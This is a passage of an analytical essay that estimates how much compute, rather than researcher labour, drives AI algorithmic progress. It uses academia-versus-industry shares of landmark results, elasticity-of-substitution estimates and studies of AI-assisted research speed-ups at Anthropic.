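On a logarithmic scale, the first two account for 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain from all methods combined might be a factor of only about 20. A company with a large cluster can therefore get far more from the same published idea than a university can, even if the university invented it.

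The exact figures for 2023 are uncertain because they extrapolate far beyond the scaling experiments, in which the Transformers had at most 29 million parameters. A small error in the slope for the LSTM would change the figures greatly, and more careful tuning might have improved the LSTM.

Other researchers disagree about how much scale matters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted formulas to published results and found that changes in how fast models improve with scale had contributed very little to progress. But compute rose steadily over the same years, so it is hard to tell from such data whether a gain came from newer methods or more compute. Gundlach and colleagues varied methods and compute separately, so their evidence is better on this point, though it comes from much smaller models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats scale dependence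 as settled. The answer also affects forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, because it determines how much progress better methods can bring on a fixed stock of hardware.

The compute-gating claim depends on whether the gain is visible at a scale a small lab can afford, and the Transformer's was. The gain of 7.9 appeared at a performance level that a modern Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, which one A100 can perform in under ten seconds. The gain includes later refinements, so the original design would have led by less. But in the 2017 paper, the smaller Transformer beat a rival translation model from Facebook on English to German with a third of the compute.

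The better balance between model size and data is a clearer example of a gain that is hard to see in small experiments. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on larger models. In 2022, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules are almost equally efficient in the range the OpenAI team tested, and differ only in larger runs. The Chinchilla experiments used about 10^23 FLOP, which would take the whole university cluster almost three days.

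Later studies traced the OpenAI team's error partly to the small size of its models, but also to parameters the team had left out of its count and a poor setting at the start of training. More careful small experiments might therefore have found the better rule without more compute. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, though they give no example.

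### Methods missing from the list

Barnett could include only methods that developers of open models describe using. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep many methods secret, and their researchers may need much larger experiments to develop them. If secret methods come mostly from inside these companies, academia's true share is below 19%. The companies' models probably also use some academic inventions, so outsiders can't tell how far below 19% the share would be.

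Developers also tend to adopt and cite their own work. DeepSeek invented five of the 17 methods that Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3, and four of the five used more than 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Excluding all five would leave academia with seven of 31 innovations, or 23%.

The list also leaves out what happens after pretraining, such as learning from human feedback and training models to reason in steps. These stages used much less compute than pretraining when Barnett wrote, which may have made them cheaper to study. Developers have since put more compute into them.

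### What the trend would mean by 2028

Barnett projects that if the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would use hardware as fast as about 1,000 H100s. The median number of operations would be 10^24, excluding innovations that need almost none. Half of new methods would then come from experiments on machines about as large as Harvard's entire cluster, or larger.

| Hardware, at 40% of peak speed | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP |
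|---|---|
| 1,100 H100s | 27 days |
| 400 H200s | 73 days |
| 16 H100s | 5 years |
| Four A100s | 63 years |

The 1,100 H100s could complete about 13 such projects a year if used for nothing else, or one if each project needed ten times its published compute. A university would have to choose a few large projects for everyone instead of letting many researchers pursue small ones, as it does now.

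The projection is rough. Barnett's 95% interval for hardware growth runs from 1.4-fold to 2.8-fold a year, and over four years those rates give results more than ten times apart. Part of the measured growth comes from DeepSeek's own recent methods, which entered the list because DeepSeek built one of the two models. Inventors used the compute they had, so a rising median does not prove that smaller experiments would have failed.

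Half of the innovations also fall below the median. Universities could still find faster ways to do the same arithmetic, such as FlashAttention, or methods whose benefits show in small models. They would find it much harder to invent ways of training across thousands of chips, or to discover rules that hold only for the largest models, unless they shared a national supercomputer or worked with a company.

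## Estimating how much compute matters from the two sectors' shares

A forecaster could easily estimate the elasticity of output to compute from the two sectors' shares of landmark results, but many different elasticities can produce the same share.

### From a share to an exponent

Suppose that the number of landmarks a sector produces is

$$M = N \times T \times k^{a}$$

where *N* is its number of researchers, *T* their average talent, *k* the compute each of them has and *a* the elasticity. This is the earlier production function written per researcher, with *a* in place of *γ*.

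Now suppose that academia has three times as many researchers as industry, each with a hundredth of the compute. If talent is equal, academia's share of the landmarks is

$$\text{share} = \frac{3 \times 0.01^{a}}{3 \times 0.01^{a} + 1}$$

The last column of the table covers the case where company researchers are ten times as productive as university researchers for reasons other than compute, such as talent, data or engineering help.

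| *a* | Academia's share, equal talent | Academia's share, company researchers ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 7% | 0.7% |

A university share of 7% fits an *a* of 0.8 if talent is equal, but it also fits an *a* of 0.3 if companies have a tenfold talent advantage. Similarly, a share of 23% fits an *a* of 0.5 with equal talent, or an *a* of 0, meaning extra compute has no effect, with the same tenfold advantage. Economists call this an identification problem. More precise counting can't solve it, because both explanations predict the same share.

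Solving for *a* shows what a forecaster has to know:

$$a = \frac{\log\left(\dfrac{n}{q \, r}\right)}{\log g}$$

Here *n* is the number of academics per company researcher, *r* is the number of academic landmarks per industry landmark, *g* is the compute gap per researcher, and *q* is the companies' other advantages combined. With a hundredfold compute gap, every tenfold increase in *q* lowers *a* by 0.5. If academia's share is 7%, *a* reaches zero when *q* is about 40.

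*q* also covers differences in what people are trying to do, so an advantage of 40 is less extreme than it sounds. If only one academic in ten aimed for the kind of result on the list, and company researchers were four times as productive as those who did, *q* would be 40.

### Errors in the other inputs

The estimate of *a* depends almost as much on the headcount and the choice of list as on *q*. The next table shows *a* for three counts from earlier sections, still assuming the hundredfold gap and equal talent. It leaves out mixed teams where the source counts them separately. The last column uses the US Census figure of 53 academic AI researchers for every 100 in industry.

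| Count | Academic and industry results | *a* with 3 academics per company researcher | *a* with 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models of 2025 | 1 and 87 | 1.21 | 0.83 |
| Methods used in leading open models | 7 and 29 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Most-cited papers of 2023 | 42 and 7 | −0.15 | −0.53 |

Some of these values make no sense. A negative *a* would mean that extra compute makes researchers less productive. An *a* above 1 would mean that hiring more researchers lowers a sector's output unless it also buys more chips. Results like these are a sign that the sectors differ in some other way or that the list is biased.

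The size of the compute gap is uncertain too. With three academics per company researcher and a 7% share, the fivefold gap in hardware at NeurIPS would imply an *a* of 2.3, while a 10,000-fold gap would imply 0.4. The typical paper on foundation models uses four GPUs and the largest projects use thousands, so the right gap to use depends on which projects produce landmarks.

A forecaster who knows only the average compute in each sector will misjudge the output of a sector that concentrates its hardware in a few projects. Suppose that 100 researchers have one unit of compute each and *a* is 0.5, so that together they produce 100 units of output. If ten of them had 9.1 units each and the other 90 had 0.1 each, total compute would be the same but output would fall to about 59.

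Comparing two dates removes the effect of any company advantage that stayed constant between them. Suppose the compute gap widened from tenfold to a hundredfold while the number of academic landmarks per industry landmark fell to a tenth of its earlier value. Then *a* would be 1 if nothing else had changed, but only 0.52 if the companies' other advantages had tripled. While the compute divide was opening, companies also hired many young academics and the pay gap grew, so a forecaster can't assume that those other advantages stayed constant.

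Even if *a* is correct for landmarks, it may be wrong for forecasting AI progress. Landmarks are extreme results, and a small rise in average project quality can produce many more of them. If project quality follows a bell curve and a landmark lies three standard deviations above the average, about one project in 740 is a landmark. Raising the average by half a standard deviation makes landmarks 4.6 times as common, and raising it by a full standard deviation makes them 17 times as common. Much of AI progress is the sum of ordinary improvements, which may increase far less with added compute.

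Finally, a share measures how landmarks are divided between the sectors, not how many there are. If both sectors got ten times the compute, academia's share would stay the same whatever the value of *a*.

### Evidence that could fix the exponent

The most useful outside evidence would show what equally able researchers achieve with different amounts of compute, as in the comparison of applicants just above and below a cut-off. With a trustworthy value of *a*, we could use academia's share to estimate how much more productive company researchers are for reasons other than compute. If *a* were 0.2, for example, they would need to be about 16 times as productive for those other reasons for academia's share to be 7%.

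Budgets offer another approach. A lab that wants the most research for its money should keep buying compute until another dollar of it brings no more than another dollar of staff time. In the simple production function, this gives

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{spending on research compute}}{\text{spending on research compute and staff}}$$

A lab that spent $3 billion on compute for research and $1 billion on research staff would have a *γ* of 0.75. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to technology in general. It sets the exponent for intellectual work at 0.7 because staff account for about 70% of spending on research and development, which leaves 0.3 for everything else. An AI company may divide its spending very differently. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of AI research spending that goes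 to capital, such as chips, rather than to people. This share is intended as a sign of automation, but it would also help to estimate *γ*.

This method assumes that a lab can buy as many chips as it wants at the market price. A lab that can't get enough chips spends less on compute than it would like, so its budget usually understates how much compute matters. Universities fit the assumption even less well, because a professor often can't spend money meant for a doctoral student on GPUs. The method also assumes that spending shares stay the same when prices change. Whether they do depends on how easily researchers can replace compute with other inputs.

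### Whether more researchers can make up for little compute

Two inputs are substitutes if a lab can easily use more of one when it lacks the other. For example, researchers can make up for a lack of compute by choosing experiments more carefully or by learning from small ones. The inputs are complements if each is of little use without the other, as when every new idea has to be tested in a large experiment.

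The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures this. It is the percentage by which a cost-conscious lab raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. The formula that allows for any *σ* other than 1 is

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where *F* is research effort, *K* research compute and *L* research labour. At a *σ* of 1 it becomes the simple production function.

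In the table, *γ* is one half. As before, academics and company researchers are equally talented, but there are three times as many academics and each has a hundredth as much compute. The last two columns show what happens to a company that starts with one unit of each input and adds labour but no compute.

| *σ* | Academia's share | Company's effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
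|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 4.3 times | 30 times |
| 1 | 23% | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 6% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| Close to 0 | 3% | No change | No change |

Academia's share falls from 48% to 3% even though talent and *γ* stay the same. A low share could therefore mean that compute has a large weight, that labour substitutes poorly for compute, or that companies have other advantages.

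With a *σ* below 1 and a fixed stock of compute, a software intelligence explosion could happen only if each discovery made the next proportional improvement easier to find. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would also be enough to produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected wages, headcounts, the rental price of GPUs and the training compute of published models, then examined how compute per employee changed as labour became more expensive relative to compute.

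The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58 when research compute was treated as an ordinary input, which makes the two good substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10 when the input was instead the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest model. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without more large experiments.

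An invented example shows how the same history can give both answers. Suppose that wages doubled, the price of an operation fell to a tenth and compute per employee rose 200-fold. Labour became 20 times as expensive relative to compute, and compute per employee grew by much more than that, so

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 200}{\ln 20} \approx 1.8$$

Now suppose that the largest models also became 1,000 times as big. An experiment at that scale would cost 100 times as much as before, or 50 times as much relative to wages. Companies could run only a fifth as many per employee, so

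$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 5}{\ln 50} \approx 0.4$$

Compute became cheap, but large experiments became expensive. If researchers need compute itself, companies replaced labour with a cheaper input, but if they need large experiments, companies kept paying for an input they couldn't do without.

The results also depend on coarse data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, which implies a very different ratio, although the two figures are probably based on different definitions of training. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimate of *σ* if the true ratio was constant, but it does if the true ratio changed over time.

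This assumption weakens the second version most, because it sets the number of large experiments a company could run. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, as a control and as part of the figure for research compute, so it is unsurprising that this version explains 98% of the variation.

They argue that adding training compute to the first version should not have changed the answer if that version were correct. But they calculated research compute from training compute, so the control could have changed the answer even if the first version were correct. The argument would be a good one if they had measured research compute separately.

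| Check | *σ* with raw compute | *σ* with large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind, which has the best wage data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| A different way to calculate compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in labour costs | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. That is true of the second column of estimates, but the first column falls below 1 with different compute prices, which means compute and labour are no longer substitutes.

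In the example with equal talent and a *γ* of one half, academia would produce about 52% of landmarks if *σ* were 2.58 and 3% if it were near zero. Academia's share in lists of models looks closer to 3%, but that isn't a good reason to choose the estimate near zero, because a *σ* of 2.58 would give the same low share if companies had a large enough advantage in talent, data or goals.

### Choosing better experiments

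Better researchers may substitute for compute more easily than more researchers do. *TastyBench*, a project to measure research judgement in language models, describes this judgement as a multiplier on compute, because a researcher who chooses experiments well learns more from each one. If a lab is limited by how many experiments it can run, ten more researchers of the same ability may add nothing, while one who needs half as many experiments to reach a result could double its output.

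Even a large advantage in judgement would make up for only part of the compute gap. If better judgement let academics learn twice as much from each unit of compute as company researchers did, a hundredfold gap would effectively be fiftyfold. With an *a* of 0.5 and no other differences, academia's share would rise from 23% to about 30%. If company researchers were instead the ones who learned twice as much, the gap would effectively be 200-fold and academia's share would fall to about 18%.

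One way to measure the difference would be to have researchers from both sectors design experiments for the same problems and have the same coding agent run them all, so that programming skill mattered little.

### The sources of progress inside Anthropic

Differences between the sectors don't affect evidence from a single company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

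These statements are compatible if training compute is distinguished from experiment compute, because better algorithms can account for most progress even when finding them depends mainly on experiment compute. Suppose that a company doubles its training compute in a year and becomes six times as efficient at using it. Better algorithms then account for 72% of the twelvefold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose also that finding those algorithms took four times the experiment compute and twice the research labour of the year before. With a *γ* of 0.45, compute would account for about 62% of the growth in research effort.

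Anthropic's spending suggests that its research compute could have grown this fast. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending includes the cost of serving customers, so we can't tell from it how much went to research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces figures on how the company divides its compute, which could help answer that question if the company keeps publishing them.

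The 10^26 figure also applies to most models, not all. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company clarified that the figure covers later training as well as pretraining. A reply to the post notes that the year's largest models could still have exceeded it.

Comparisons between individual models support Kaplan's point about methods. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures for three OpenAI models that predicted text almost equally well after pretraining. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored 137. The main difference was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. The comparison shows that pretraining alone doesn't determine capability,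 but reinforcement learning also uses compute, so it doesn't show that capability rose without additional compute.

"Algorithmic progress" is a broad category too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each year. For training runs of 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Four A100s could finish one run of that size in under six hours, so many academics could do such a study. The results may differ in much larger models.

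The split between methods and compute can depend on the amount of compute at which one measures it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that brings a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 operations and a fourfold gain at 10^25. Someone who measures at the larger size will give the method more credit than someone who measures at the smaller size, who will credit mostly the growth in compute. Davidson thinks companies measure their progress every few months, which would keep the difference small.

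### What AI assistance adds to the estimate

The most detailed outside study of a company's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks on the study, had access to internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

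The speed-up could be from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4-fold when one includes models from other companies. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check why METR attributed so much of the speed-up to AI.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more productive the researchers must have become. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. When labour and experiment compute have equal weight, that takes four to nine times as much labour, because

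$$\text{labour increase} = (\text{speed-up in methods})^{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

and the exponent is 2 when *γ* is one half. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what such a number means. A fourfold increase would be as useful to the company as having its staff do four hours of work in every hour, without AI.

Running this calculation in reverse also gives an estimate of *γ*. Anthropic employees have informally put their own increase at about 12-fold, according to Cotra. Together with a two- to threefold speed-up in methods, this gives a *γ* between 0.56 and 0.72. If experiment compute had also risen to twice its earlier trend, the same figures would give 0.77 to 1. These estimates are too uncertain to use in a forecast. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and the formula overstates *γ* because it ignores the growing difficulty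 of finding new ideas. But the calculation doesn't depend on any difference between universities and companies, and better measurements would improve it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR attributed too much of the speed-up to AI assistance. A company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to give them more compute for experiments. Using a model in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and research compute 0.45, Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the speed-up falls from 80% to under 50%. For example, if both inputs had grown by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of their joint effect, and AI's share would be 55% of 80%, or 44%.

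Whether to count that extra compute as a separate cause from AI assistance depends on the question. If Anthropic bought it because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI assistance was the original cause of the whole gain. But a forecaster asking what would happen with a fixed stock of chips should use the lower figure. Compute spending that was already growing fourfold a year would not by itself explain a speed-up. For compute to explain one, research compute would have to grow faster than before, perhaps because the company moved chips from other uses.

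The speed-up is also some evidence against the lowest values of *σ*. With a *σ* of 0.5 and equal weights, more labour could at most double research effort on a fixed stock of compute, and a doubling is at the bottom of the range Cotra thinks necessary. Either labour replaces compute more easily than a *σ* of 0.5 implies, or compute has a smaller weight, or Anthropic gave its researchers more compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version.

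A longer history of benchmark scores can't separate these explanations either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier kinds of model. But developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer in the same few months, so the scores alone can't show which change mattered.

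The distinction between labour and compute is itself becoming less clear. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the compute that runs AI agents as a separate input from the compute for experiments, though both can help to find new methods. If agents supply a share *s* of a company's research labour, then one percent more compute of both kinds raises research effort by about

$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s$$

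percent. With a *γ* of 0.45 and half the labour from agents, the total is about 0.73. Compute could therefore matter more in 2026 than it did when companies first took the lead, even if experiments had become no more important.

The formula treats an agent's work as a perfect replacement for a person's. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead models research as many tasks that complement one another, some of which only humans can do. More efficient agents get more done on the tasks they can already handle, while more capable agents also leave fewer tasks to humans. Extra compute for agents would then help less and less until the agents learned to do the remaining tasks. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, so it can't show which limit a company would reach first.

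### What a forecaster can use

At most, the shares suggest that compute helps research that needs large experiments, but not how much. Academia does worst on lists of large models, and the few academic methods in leading open models mostly needed little compute. Both findings are what one would expect if compute helped, and they agree with the evidence on methods for training across many chips. For AI research as a whole, the shares don't show even whether compute helps, since the list of most-cited papers gives a negative *a* if talent is equal in the two sectors.

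A forecaster can put bounds on *a* by stating some assumptions. With a 7% share for academia, three academics per company researcher and a hundredfold compute gap, *a* is at most 0.8 if companies are at no disadvantage in anything other than compute. If companies' other advantages are no more than tenfold, *a* is at least 0.3. The upper bound would be too low if companies kept many of their landmark methods secret, because academia's true share would then be below 7%.

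A range of 0.3 to 0.8 for *a* is too wide for most forecasts. In Erdil's case of an industry with 30 times less compute, output with the same researchers would fall to 36% of its original level if *a* were 0.3, but to 7% if *a* were 0.8. Both figures assume a *σ* of 1, and the shares alone can't be used to estimate *σ*. Forecasters should therefore take both parameters from experiments or companies' own records, and treat current estimates of *σ* as consistent with almost anything from near-perfect complements to strong substitutes.
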